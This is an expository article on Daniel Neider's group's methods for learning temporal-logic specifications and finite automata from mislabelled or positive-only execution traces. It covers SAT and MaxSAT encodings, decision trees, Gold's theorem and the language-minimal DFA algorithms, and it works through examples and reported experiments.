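# Daniel Neider's work on inferring specifications from noisy or positive-only data

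## Learning a specification from examples of behaviour

Daniel Neider, a computer scientist, holds the chair for verification and formal guarantees of machine learning at TU Dortmund University in Germany. His group combines machine learning with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that hardware and software behave correctly. The group's topics include methods that help people write formal specifications, according to his page at RC Trust, the research centre for trustworthy data science to which he belongs.

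A formal specification states, in a logical language, what a system must and must not do. Verification checks the system against this specification, which somebody has to write. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) call that manual work tedious and error-prone, and describe the shortage of usable specifications as a major bottleneck. Since 2018, Neider has worked with Ivan Gavran, Rajarshi Roy, Jean-Raphaël Gaglione and others on an alternative, which is to learn specifications from recorded runs of the system. An engineer supplies runs marked as wanted or unwanted, and an algorithm searches for a short formula that is true of the wanted runs and false of the unwanted ones.

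### Traces, formulas and automata

The engineer first chooses a finite set of propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the system, such as *water*, *wall* and *goal* for a mobile robot. A trace lists the propositions that are true at each time step. In the trace { }, {wall}, {goal}, no proposition is true at the first step, the robot touches a wall at the second, and it reaches the goal at the third. In automata theory, a trace is called a *word* and each of its steps a *symbol*.

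Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, adds operators for time to the usual *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and *if–then* (→). Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace:

- X φ ("next") is true if another step follows and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

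A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) illustrate the logic with a robot that should reach its goal without touching a wall or stepping into water: (¬water ∧ ¬wall) U goal. The trace above violates this formula. A robot that avoids water and walls but stands still short of the goal for the whole recording also violates it, because U requires the robot to reach the goal eventually. A robot that reaches the goal and drives into the water one step later satisfies it, because the formula does not constrain what happens after the robot reaches the goal.

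Their other example is the rule that a grant must eventually follow every request, written G(request → F grant). On finite traces, the grant has to come before the recording stops. A trace that ends just after a request violates the rule, even if the system would have granted the request a moment later.

Neider's group also learns deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA has finitely many states, including one initial state and some final states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The automaton reads a word symbol by symbol and accepts it if it ends in a final state. Three states are enough for the robot: *under way* (initial), *arrived* (final) and *failed*. From *under way*, a step with the goal leads to *arrived*, a step with water or a wall but no goal leads to *failed*, and any other step changes nothing. The automaton never leaves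 *arrived* or *failed*.

The language of a formula or automaton is the set of all words it accepts. One description is stricter than another if its language is a proper subset of the other's. For example, G(¬water ∧ ¬wall) ∧ F goal is stricter than the robot formula because it also forbids water and walls after the robot reaches the goal.

The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas, so the robot formula has size 7 and the formula for requests and grants has size 5. The size of a DFA is its number of states. A formula can be much smaller than the smallest equivalent DFA. *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (Roy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Neider supervised, gives the example that q must hold exactly n steps after every p. The formula grows in proportion to n, while the smallest DFA needs on the order of 2ⁿ states because it must track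 which of the last n steps contained p. DFAs can also express languages that no LTLf formula can, such as the set of all traces of even length.

### The exact learner

The learning problem takes as input a sample, which consists of a finite set of positive examples and a finite set of negative ones. No trace belongs to both sets. A formula fits the sample if every positive example satisfies it and every negative example violates it.

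It is easy to find a formula that fits the examples. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, one can use a chain of X operators to describe the first step at which they differ, then join these small formulas with *and* and *or*. The resulting formula just lists differences in the data, so it is far too long to read and helps little in classifying new traces. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) therefore look for the smallest formula that fits. To their knowledge, their algorithm was the first that could learn arbitrary formulas of linear temporal logic without a template from the user.

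The algorithm uses a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that finds true/false values satisfying a propositional formula, or shows that none exist. The main task is to construct, for a given n, a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some temporal formula of size n fits the sample.

Neider and Gavran begin with the syntax graph of the unknown formula. Each node holds an operator or a proposition, and an operator's edges lead to its operands. A subformula that occurs twice gets only one node. For example, (p U G q) ∨ (F G q) has eight nodes as a tree but six as a graph, because G q is shared, and the formula's size is also six. Neider and Gavran number the nodes from 1 to n so that every child has a smaller number than its parent. The root is therefore node n, and node 1 must be a proposition.

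One family of variables records which operator or proposition each node carries, and two more record its left and right children. Constraints ensure that each node has exactly one label and that its left and right children are unique, so any solution describes a well-formed formula.

To connect the formula to the data, the encoding adds a variable y(i, t) for every example, node i and time step t. This variable represents the truth value at step t of the subformula at node i. The constraints on these variables follow the definitions of the operators. If node i is labelled ¬ and its child is node j, y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t) at every step. If node i is labelled X, y(i, t) equals y(j, t+1) at every step except the last, where it is false. Finally, y(n, 0), the value of the whole formula at the first step, must be true for each positive example and false for each negative one.

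For G(request → F grant) and the trace {request}, {grant}, {request}, the variables take these values:

| Node | Label | Children | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | none | true | false | true |
| 2 | grant | none | false | true | false |
| 3 | F | 2 | true | true | false |
| 4 | → | 1, 3 | true | true | false |
| 5 | G | 4 | false | false | false |

The trace ends on an unanswered request, which makes F grant false at step 2 and the root false throughout. The formula therefore remains a candidate if the sample lists this trace as negative, but the constraints rule it out if the trace is listed as positive. During the search, the solver has to find the labels, children and truth values at the same time.

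The algorithm builds the propositional formula for n = 1 and calls the solver, then does the same for n = 2, n = 3 and so on until a solution appears, from which it reads off the temporal formula. The loop must end, because the long catalogue of differences always fits. Since every smaller size has already failed, the result is a smallest formula that fits all the data, and Neider and Gavran prove this as a theorem. Several smallest formulas with different languages may fit the same sample, however. The algorithm has no preference among them, though a user can ask it for further ones. (Neider and Gavran worked with infinite traces that eventually repeat, as a server that never stops would produce; the finite version described here follows Roy.)

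On synthetic samples of 50 to 5,000 traces, the exact learner frequently timed out when a sample had more than about 2,000. Neider and Gavran also built a faster variant, which learns formulas for small subsets of the data and combines them in a decision tree. In its best setting it finished on all 192 samples, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest formula, and its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) proved that deciding whether a formula of at most a given size fits a sample is NP-complete when formulas may contain any number of two-place operators such as ∧ or U. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm for this problem is fast on every sample.

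### Wrong labels and missing negative examples

The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that negative examples are available. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) list measurement noise and uncertainty in classifying the traces as causes of wrong labels. Roy's thesis adds environmental disturbances and unintended user interventions.

An exact learner must fit every label, including wrong ones. Suppose a technician mislabels one of the robot's runs through the water as good. The formula (¬water ∧ ¬wall) U goal no longer fits the data, and the solver may have to try larger and larger formulas until it finds one that fits that run too. Gaglione and colleagues observed in 2021 that classifying noisy data perfectly often produces complex formulas, which are hard to interpret. Their learner uses MaxSAT, an optimising variant of SAT, and tolerates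 errors on a fraction κ of the examples.

Sometimes there are no negative examples. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that for medical devices and self-driving cars, a negative example may be an injured patient or a pedestrian hit by a car, and nobody may stage such events to complete a data set. Often the engineer also has only a black box, a system whose inner workings can't be inspected, and can record only the runs it produces. Without negative examples, the smallest fitting formula is *true*, which every trace satisfies, and the smallest automaton has one state and accepts everything. Roy and colleagues therefore require the model to be language-minimal, meaning that no other model within the size bound accepts all the examples and has a strictly smaller language.

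### Describing behaviour and stating an intention

The word *positive* has two meanings in this literature. Neider and Roy use it for desired behaviour, which implies that someone has judged each run. For a black box, Roy and colleagues use it for any run the system can produce. The algorithms treat both alike, but a formula learned from desired runs generalises a person's judgements and is a candidate for a specification, while one learned from a black box generalises the system's actual behaviour, including its faults. If a robot crosses a wet floor in every recorded run, the learned formula may well permit or even require that, and the robot will then pass a check against the formula.

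An example in Roy's thesis shows both uses. An office robot fetches coffee through doors 1 and 2 and gets stuck whenever one of them is closed, although a longer route through doors 3 and 4 is always open. One formula explains the failures by stating that if the robot finds door 1 or 2 closed, it never collects coffee afterwards. Another sets a requirement for a better robot, which must find door 3 and then door 4 open after finding door 1 or 2 closed. The recorded runs support the explanation, while the requirement comes from a designer who has seen the floor plan and wants the robot to deliver the coffee.

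Roy writes the explanation as F((¬d1 ∨ ¬d2) → G X ¬coffee). If both doors are open at even one step, this formula is true whatever happens later, because an *if–then* statement with a false premise is true. The English explanation corresponds to G((¬d1 ∨ ¬d2) → ¬X F coffee), which means that whenever door 1 or door 2 is closed, no later step has coffee. The slip is small, but it shows how easy it is to write a formula by hand that doesn't match the intended meaning.

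Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, rely on human judgement throughout. Their intended user knows what the system should do, cannot write it in logic, and only judges traces and answers questions in plain language. In their example a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point two formulas fit every label so far. One requires only that a delivery follow each pickup, and the other also forbids a second pickup in between. The learner presents the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, the user rejects it, and the more permissive formula drops out. Recordings of a robot that happens to carry one object at a time could never have settled whether carrying two is forbidden. (The user in this run was a program that knew the target formula; it labelled 16 traces in all.)

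In *A Peek Into The Black Box*, an article in TU Dortmund's research magazine, Neider presents the work primarily as a way to describe what a system does. He gives his mission as "trust through understanding" and his working hypothesis as "It's difficult to trust a system without knowing exactly how it works." He wants to give technicians who build AI into their products a kind of fact sheet, with formulas for what the system always does, what it never does, and what it does next if a certain event occurs.

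Neider's standard illustration is an elevator. A conventional program might always send the car back to the ground floor after a trip. A learning controller collects waiting times, travel times and perhaps passengers' ratings, and learns a behaviour that probably works very well on those data but that nobody can explain. His group would observe this controller and describe its behaviour in the engineers' own language. The engineers might then notice that it does not account for a special fire-protection rule, and retrain it on other data.

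In this example, the learned formulas describe the elevator's behaviour, and the engineers supply the fire rule. If no recording contains a fire alarm, the formulas cannot show what the elevator does during one. The engineers have to notice that gap, which they can do only if they already know the rule. Neider calls the work fundamental research. A prototype has produced descriptions that experts could understand for small systems, such as an autonomous drone, and he says the next step is trials with engineers.

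## Learning when some examples are mislabelled

In 2021, Gaglione and colleagues adapted the exact learner to samples with some wrong labels by replacing its SAT solver with a MaxSAT solver. In *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data* (2022), Gaglione, Neider and colleagues extended the method from yes-or-no facts to real-valued signals.

### Loss and the threshold κ

The loss of a formula φ on a sample S is the fraction of examples that φ misclassifies:

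l(S, φ) = (number of positive examples that violate φ + number of negative examples that satisfy φ) / |S|

The user sets a threshold κ between 0 and 1, and the learner looks for a smallest formula whose loss is at most κ. Setting κ to 0 gives the exact problem.

The argument for this threshold is that it can limit the size of the learned formula even when some labels are wrong. Suppose that a formula ψ produced the labels and that somebody then flipped a few of them. On the clean data, the exact learner returns a formula no larger than ψ, because ψ fits. This bound is no longer guaranteed on the noisy data, which ψ does not fit. With the threshold, ψ is still an admissible answer if its loss on the noisy sample is at most κ, so the smallest admissible formula is no larger than ψ.

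The argument requires an upper estimate of the noise. Even with one, it bounds only the size of the learned formula and does not show that the learner recovers ψ. The learned formula and ψ can disagree on at most a fraction 2κ of the examples, since one of them must misclassify each example on which they disagree. They may differ much more on traces outside the sample.

### Hard and soft constraints

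A MaxSAT solver takes hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy, and soft constraints, each with a weight. Among the solutions, it searches for one that maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft constraints.

Gaglione and colleagues keep the exact learner's encoding, which uses a syntax graph of n nodes and variables y(i, t) for the truth value of node i at step t. The constraints that make the graph a valid formula are hard, and so are those that tie y(i, t) to the meaning of the operators. If the solver could break the latter, it could set the formula's truth value on each trace to match the trace's label. Only the label constraints are soft, with one per example on y(n, 0), the value of the whole formula.

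Each example gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, every example weighs 1/|S|. An example's soft constraint has the same weight as the example and is satisfied exactly when the formula's classification matches the label. The loss is the total weight of the misclassified examples, so the satisfied constraints weigh 1 minus the loss. A solution that maximizes this weight therefore describes a formula with the lowest loss among all formulas of size n.

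The hard constraints always have a solution, because formulas of every size exist and one can calculate their truth values on the traces. A SAT solver often finds that no formula of size n fits, whereas the MaxSAT solver returns the best formula of that size. The learner again increases n step by step, but stops as soon as the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ. As with the exact learner, the loop must end. Theemerging formula is a smallest one within the threshold, because every smaller formula had a loss above κ.

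### One wrong label in twenty

Let p mean that a pump is running. In ten good runs, with lengths from 3 to 12, p holds at every step. In ten faulty runs, p holds for 2 to 11 steps and then fails at the last step. A technician mislabels the faulty run with six steps of p as good, which leaves 11 positive and 9 negative examples, each with weight 0.05.

| Threshold κ | Result | Size | Errors in 20 |
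|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | a perfect fit, such as G p ∨ XXXXXX ¬p | at most 10 | 0 |
| from 0.05 to just under 0.45 | G p | 2 | 1 |
| 0.45 and above | p | 1 | 9 |

The formula p checks only the first step, where the pump is running in all 20 runs, so it misclassifies all nine negative examples. G p misclassifies only the mislabelled run. The formula in the first row fits perfectly because it makes an exception for that run. Its six X operators lead to the seventh step, where p is false in this run. The shorter faulty runs have no seventh step, and in the longer ones p is still true there.

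The last row shows the drawback of a high threshold. At κ = 0.45, the learner stops at p and never tries formulas of size 2, even though the true formula G p has a loss far below κ and the size bound holds.

The learner also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare event. Suppose the technician was right and the pump may stop after exactly six steps to flush a filter. The sample is the same, so at κ = 0.05 the learner again returns G p and discards the only evidence of the exception. Ignoring an odd case can also help. Lequen's 2026 workshop paper, *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, uses MaxSAT to learn formulas that recognise individual planning agents. One of these formulas misses an unusually small training problem but classifies every test trace correctly.

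### Decision trees over formulas

The MaxSAT learner has to find the whole formula at once, which becomes slow for large formulas. Gaglione and colleagues therefore also build decision trees, as Neider and Gavran had done with their exact learner. Each inner node holds a small temporal formula. A trace that satisfies the formula goes left, any other trace goes right, and the leaf it reaches is labelled either *true* or *false*. Any such tree is equivalent to a single formula. For example, a tree that accepts all traces that violate φ₁, and accepts the others only if they satisfy φ₂, is equivalent to (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ ¬φ₁.

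At each node, if one class makes up at most a fraction κ of the traces, the algorithm creates a leaf for the other class. Otherwise it uses MaxSAT to find a smallest formula whose score reaches a second threshold μ, splits the traces with that formula and repeats the procedure on both parts. Raising μ leads to fewer nodes with larger formulas.

The obvious score is 1 minus the loss, but it fails on lopsided samples. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of one positive and 99 negative traces with μ = 0.9. The formula *false* classifies 99% of them correctly, so the algorithm chooses it, and all 100 traces go right. The algorithm then faces the same 100 traces again and never finishes. (This requires a κ below 0.01. With a larger κ, the algorithm creates the leaf *false* immediately and treats the one positive trace as noise.)

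To prevent such empty splits, Gaglione and colleagues give each class half of the total weight. The positive trace now weighs 0.5 and each negative one about 0.005, so *false* scores only 0.5. So does any other formula that sends all traces to the same side, because it classifies one class correctly and the other incorrectly. A formula that scores more than 0.5 must therefore leave traces on both sides. The algorithm also runs the solver with all labels swapped and keeps the better split, because a formula that misclassifies nearly every trace separates the classes as well as its negation does.

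A finished tree has a loss of at most κ, since each leaf is wrong about at most that fraction of the traces that reach it. Applying the threshold to each leaf is stricter than applying it to the whole tree. At κ = 0.05, a leaf with fewer than 20 traces may not contain any errors. In the pump example with μ = 0.8, the root is G p, which sends the ten good runs left and the other ten right, where the mislabelled run makes up 10%. The algorithm keeps splitting until it has separated that run from the rest, so the tree fits the wrong label.

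### Speed and size on noisy samples

For their main experiment, Gaglione and colleagues generated 148 samples from 12 formulas that follow common specification patterns. Each sample contains between 12 and 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. In a second copy of each sample, they flipped up to 5% of the labels at random. They limited each run to 900 seconds.

| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Average size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Average size, noisy |
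|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (SAT) | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |
| SAT trees, κ = 0.05 | 51 | 5.92 | 127 | 9.62 |
| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.8 | 23 | 6.77 | 85 | 7.05 |
| MaxSAT trees, κ = 0.05, μ = 0.6 | 7 | 30.91 | 38 | 56.55 |

The noise raised the exact learner's timeouts from 36 to 124. MaxSAT saves time at larger thresholds because it stops at a smaller formula size. It saves no time when both learners return formulas of the same size. At κ = 0.001, which allows at most one error even in the largest samples, MaxSAT took 357 seconds on average on clean data, against 293 for SAT, because maximising is harder than finding any solution.

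Raising κ from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the timeouts on noisy data by more than half, although no sample had more than 5% wrong labels. Some of that speedup probably comes from accepting formulas that also misclassify correctly labelled examples. The trees with μ = 0.6 had about as few timeouts, but a formula with more than 50 distinct subformulas is too hard to read to be a good specification.

These tables give running time and formula size, but not how many runs recovered the original formula or how accurate the learned formulas were on new traces. The sizes suggest that the learner did not usually recover the exact formula at κ = 0.1. As written, the 12 original formulas have sizes from 2 to 19, and nine of them have size 5 or more. At κ = 0.1, the learner finished on 108 of the 148 noisy samples, and the formulas it learned had an average size of 2.54.

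Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, measured accuracy on new traces. They built their own MaxSAT learner to compare with a neural network, and trained both on samples of 1,000 traces, with and without 1% flipped labels. The exact SAT learner exceeded the five-minute limit on every noisy sample. The MaxSAT learner came close to the network's accuracy but never got beyond formulas of size 3. In one case the target was b ∨ G ¬a ∨ (b R a), where b R a means that a holds up to and including the first step with b, or to the end if b never occurs. The MaxSAT learner returned plain b, which classified 91% of the traces correctly. A user who saw only the accuracy might take that for a good result, even though b contains no temporal operators. The network found the exact target in this case, though it sometimes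 produced formulas too large to read.

Neider and Roy's survey compares five learners for noisy data. Only the MaxSAT learner guarantees a smallest formula. Two others enumerate formulas directly. Scarlet, which Neider and Roy helped develop, collects temporal patterns from the sample, such as "q and later r", and combines them. The other runs on graphics processors and drops any formula that behaves like an earlier one on the sample; Neider and Roy consider it perhaps the most scalable of all. The remaining two train graph neural networks and extract a formula from the weights. They can handle large noisy data sets but offer no guarantees.

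### Real-valued signals

Many systems produce measurements such as speeds and angles instead of yes-or-no facts. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons such as speed < 30 and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, G[0,60] (speed < 30 ∧ angle < 60) requires a vehicle to stay below both limits for the first 60 seconds. Gaglione and colleagues apply the same loop to STL with a MaxSMT solver, which extends MaxSAT to arithmetic. The user specifies which quantities the formula may compare, and the solver chooses the formula's structure, numerical limits and time intervals.

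They tested this version on a simulated ball-pushing robot trained by reinforcement learning. The recorded traces fall into four strategies. For each strategy, the sample contains 150 traces that follow it and 150 that follow one of the others, with seven features measured at each time step. For one strategy, the learner found F[1,3) (s₀ = 0) in 37 seconds. This formula of size 2 requires the yes-or-no feature s₀ to be 0 at step 1 or step 2, and it misclassifies 58 of the 300 traces (19.33%). A formula of size 3, (s₅ > 0.003) U[1,3) (s₀ = 0), misclassifies only 47 (15.67%), but finding it took 38 minutes, well over the 900-second limit. The decision trees could classify all four samples perfectly, which the whole-formula learner could not do within the time limit.

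In an overview of the method, Gaglione and colleagues describe κ as the percentage of noise to tolerate. In the robot study, nobody had flipped any labels, and the misclassified traces are better explained by the simplicity of the formulas. There κ limits how rough a description the user will accept. A formula that misclassifies nearly one trace in five may help explain a strategy but would be a poor basis for verification.

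### Noise inside the traces

So far only the labels could be wrong, but a faulty sensor can also corrupt the trace itself, for instance by missing a step at which the pump was off. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume that each record differs from the true trace by at most k flips, where one flip changes the truth value of one proposition at one step. For the record {a}, {b} and k = 1, there are five possible true traces: the record itself and four versions with one flip. The learned formula has to classify at least one version of each record correctly, and κ limits the fraction of records for which it fails. The number of versions grows quickly with k, from 31 at k = 1 to 31,931 at k = 4 for a record with ten steps and three propositions.

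This freedom also makes the data less informative. In the pump example with k = 1, the learner may treat the mislabelled run as seven steps of p, which removes the conflict with G p. But it may also treat every negative run as having the pump off at the first step. The formula p then fits all 20 records without error, and since it is smaller than G p, the learner returns it even at κ = 0.

Fahim and colleagues tested their learner on ten corrupted data sets with known target formulas. They compared it with the MaxSAT learner and a modified version that lets the user require certain propositions in the formula. Four data sets concern an air-conditioning system with the rule G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. With κ = 0.25, the new learner returned G(AC → occupied) three times and a long formula with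 no clear interpretation once. The shorter formula means that the air conditioning runs only when somebody is in the room. As Fahim and colleagues acknowledge, it omits the temperature and reverses the direction of the rule. The new learner took between 6.5 and 73.1 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 2.3 seconds for the modified MaxSAT learner.

The other six data sets use common patterns, with κ between 0.14 and 0.25. Fahim and colleagues report that their learner recovered part of the temporal structure in five of the six. For F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) it returned ¬x₀ U x₁, which differs from the target only on traces where x₁ never occurs. But for G ¬x₀ and F x₀ it returned ¬x₀ and x₀, losing the temporal operator as in the pump example.

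None of the ten learned formulas is equivalent to its target, and in four cases the modified MaxSAT learner returned the same formula. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. So far they have compared each learned formula with its target by reading the two side by side, and they plan to develop a formal measure of the distance between them.

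## Learning an automaton from positive examples only

Without negative examples, an automaton that accepts every word fits the data, and so does one that accepts only the recorded words. Bordais and Neider (2025) point out in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that neither gives any insight into the system. The problem is ill-posed because many automata between these extremes also fit, and the data alone provide no basis for choosing among them.

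### Gold's result

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that collecting more positive examples does not solve this problem in general. In his setting, a learner reads an endless sequence that contains every word of an unknown language and no other words. After each word, the learner guesses a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. Gold's result implies that no learner can do this for every language that some DFA accepts.

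To see why, take any learner and show it the word a again and again. The language might be just {a}, so the learner must eventually guess {a}. Once it does, show it aa until it guesses {a, aa}, then aaa until it guesses {a, aa, aaa}, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that finite language. If it makes them all, the sequence contains every word made up of one or more a's, and the learner fails on that infinite language because it has changed its guess infinitely often. Negative examples would remove the difficulty, because if the language were {a, aa}, the word aaa would eventually appear with a negative label.

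Cognitive scientists have used the theorem to argue that children must have an innate ability specific to language, although Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on exactly what it shows. For decades, research on learning from positive examples focused on other models that are easier to learn, such as hidden Markov models.

### A size bound and a minimal language

Avellaneda and Petrenko (2018), in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, made the problem well-defined with two extra conditions. The user gives a set P of positive words and a bound n, and the learner must find a DFA that

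- accepts every word in P,
- has at most n states, and
- is language-minimal among the DFAs that meet the first two conditions.

Language minimality excludes the automaton that accepts everything whenever a stricter one is available. The size bound prevents the learner from just listing the examples, if n is small enough, and keeps the automaton readable.

An invented example shows how the two conditions interact. The letter a stands for a time step when a pump is on, and b for a step when it is off. The positive examples are a, aa and aaa, so the pump was on throughout all three recordings.

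| Bound n | Language-minimal answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | every word |
| 2 | "only a's, or the empty word"; "ends in a" |
| 3 | "one or more a's and nothing else" |
| 4 | several, including the answer for n = 3 and "ends in a run of a's whose length is not a multiple of 4" |
| 5 or more | exactly a, aa and aaa |

A one-state automaton accepts either everything or nothing, so at n = 1 the learner must return the one that accepts everything. At n = 2 there are two answers, and neither language contains the other. The empty word belongs only to the language "only a's, or the empty word", and ba belongs only to "ends in a". Under the first language, the pump can never be off, while under the second it can be off at any step except the last. The algorithm by Roy and colleagues returns only one language-minimal automaton, and they leave the search for all of them to future work.

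The odd rule at n = 4 comes from an automaton that counts a's in a cycle of four states and restarts after each b. It rejects aaaa, which "one or more a's" accepts, so neither language contains the other. At n = 5 the automaton has enough states to list the examples. A larger bound therefore does not always give a better description.

Avellaneda and Petrenko describe their modified problem as identifiable in the limit, while Roy and colleagues write that the method cannot overcome the difficulties Gold showed. The two statements are compatible because the first assumes a fixed bound n on the number of states, and only finitely many languages have a DFA within that bound. If the true language is one of them, finitely many examples eventually rule out every candidate that does not contain all of it. The true language is then contained in every remaining candidate, so it is the only language-minimal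 answer. In the pump example with n = 2, adding the recording ba leaves "ends in a" as the only answer.

Gold's result applies when no bound is known in advance. In practice, the user has to choose n without knowing how many states the true language needs. If n is too small, the learner cannot find the true language however much data it gets, and the user cannot detect the mistake from positive examples, because the automaton that accepts everything always fits them. Even if n is large enough, the user cannot tell whether the sample contains the examples needed to identify the language. For a finite sample, the two conditions therefore guarantee a tight description of the examples but not the true language.

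### The effect of a wrong positive example

Suppose someone mistakenly adds the recording ab, in which the pump stops at the second step. At n = 2, both previous answers fail, and the only language-minimal answer is "contains an a", which requires the pump to be on at least once.

| Answer at n = 2 | Accepted words of length 3 |
|---|---|
| "only a's, or the empty word" | 1 of 8 |
| "ends in a" | 4 of 8 |
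| "contains an a" (after adding ab) | 7 of 8 |

The MaxSAT learner could have treated ab as one of the errors that the threshold κ allows. Here, every positive example is a hard constraint, so a single bad recording can considerably enlarge the learned language. The size of the effect depends on n. With five states, an automaton can accept exactly a, aa, aaa and ab, so the mistake adds only one word.

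Simply letting the learner ignore a fraction of the positive examples would be unsafe. Because the learner prefers smaller languages, it would tend to drop the examples that enlarge the language most, and those may show rare but genuine behaviour.

### The symbolic algorithm

Roy and colleagues search directly for a language-minimal automaton. Their algorithm starts with the automaton that accepts every word. It then uses a SAT solver to look for a DFA with at most n states that accepts all the positive words and has a strictly smaller language than the current automaton. If the solver finds one, that DFA becomes the current automaton and the search repeats. If none exists, the current automaton is language-minimal and the algorithm returns it. The loop ends because there are finitely many DFAs with at most n states, and none can appear twice while the language keeps shrinking.

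The propositional formula for each call has four parts. The first uses variables to record where each transition of the new automaton leads and which states are final, with constraints ensuring that each state has exactly one successor for each letter. The second part makes the new automaton accept the positive words. Variables track the state it reaches after each prefix of a positive word, and the state it reaches after each whole word must be final.

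The third part ensures that the new language is contained in the current one. The encoding cannot test infinitely many words separately, so it runs both automata together and tracks pairs of states, of which there are at most n². The pair (q, q′) is reachable if some word takes the current automaton to q and the new one to q′. The constraints mark the pair of initial states and, for every marked pair and every letter, the pair that follows. They forbid any marked pair in which the current automaton rejects and the new one accepts.

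Suppose that the current automaton accepts the words that contain an a, and that the solver is considering "ends in a":

| Word leading to the pair | Current: "contains an a" | New: "ends in a" |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | rejects | rejects |
| a | accepts | accepts |
| ab | accepts | rejects |

No other pair is reachable, because only a word that ends in a but contains no a could reach the forbidden pair. The new language is therefore contained in the current one.

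The fourth part ensures that the containment is strict by requiring at least one word, such as ab in the example, that the current automaton accepts and the new one rejects. The encoding cannot reuse the marked pairs for this, because the solver may also mark pairs that no word reaches. In the containment check these extra marks only add restrictions, but here the solver could use them to meet the requirement even when no such word exists. The solver therefore has to construct a run of both automata on one word. A word of length at most n² is enough, since there are only n² pairs and a shortest word to any of them never visits the same pair twice.

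When several language-minimal automata exist, the solver's intermediate answers can determine which one the algorithm returns. In the pump example, if the solver first proposes "contains an a", the algorithm can only return "ends in a", because "contains an a" excludes the empty word. If the solver first proposes "contains an even number of b's", the algorithm can only return "only a's, or the empty word". Both results satisfy the definition, although they describe the pump very differently.

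### Comparison with the counterexample-guided method

The method of Avellaneda and Petrenko also calls a SAT solver repeatedly, but it guides the search with artificial negative examples. Its list of negative words starts empty. In each round, the solver looks for a DFA that accepts all the positive words and rejects every listed word. The method then adds a word to the list to rule out an automaton it no longer needs to consider.

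Roy and colleagues criticise this method because many rounds do not lead to a smaller language. Suppose that "ends in a" is the best automaton so far and that ab is on the list. The solver may return "only a's, or the empty word", since it accepts the positive words and rejects ab. This automaton is no stricter than "ends in a", so the method has to add another word, such as the empty word, to exclude it. The symbolic algorithm avoids such rounds because it requires every new automaton to have a strictly smaller language than the last.

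To compare the two methods, Roy and colleagues generated 28 random DFAs with 2 to 10 states and drew 1,000 positive words of length 1 to 10 from each. They capped n at 10 and stopped each run after 1,000 seconds. In both methods they used two shortcuts from Avellaneda and Petrenko: increasing the number of states one by one, and starting without any positive words and adding one only when the current automaton rejected it.

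On average, the symbolic algorithm needed 0.14 times as many iterations as the counterexample-guided method but took 1.09 times as long. Its larger propositional formulas evidently added about as much time as the fewer iterations saved. The average run times therefore don't support Roy and colleagues' claim that it needs less computation, which they base on the number of iterations. They compare only speed and do not report how often the learned automaton had the same language as the one that generated the words.

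### Counting accepted words

The symbolic algorithm might still need very many steps, since the best known bound on their number grows exponentially with n. Bordais and Neider therefore compare automata by how many words of length at most 2n − 2 they accept, rather than by their languages. They look for a DFA with the lowest count among those that have at most n states and accept all the positive words.

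The length 2n − 2 comes from a known theorem that two DFAs with at most n states each and different languages differ on some word of at most this length. The proof groups the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, so that states in the same group accept the same words of length at most k. For k = 0, the groups are the final and the non-final states. Each increase in k either splits a group or changes nothing, and once an increase changes nothing, no later one does either. Since there are at most 2n groups, the splitting stops after at most 2n − 2 steps.

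It follows that an automaton with the lowest count is language-minimal. Suppose that automaton A has the lowest count but that the language of some permitted automaton B is a strict subset of A's. By the theorem, A accepts some word of length at most 2n − 2 that B rejects. Since A also accepts every word that B accepts, B's count is lower than A's, which contradicts the assumption.

The bound 2n − 2 is the smallest that works for every n ≥ 2. For example, with n = 3 and the single letter a, one automaton can accept only a while another accepts a, aaaa, aaaaaaa and so on. They first differ at aaaa, which has length 4 = 2n − 2. Counting accepted words only up to length 3 would give the same number for both, although the first language is a strict subset of the second.

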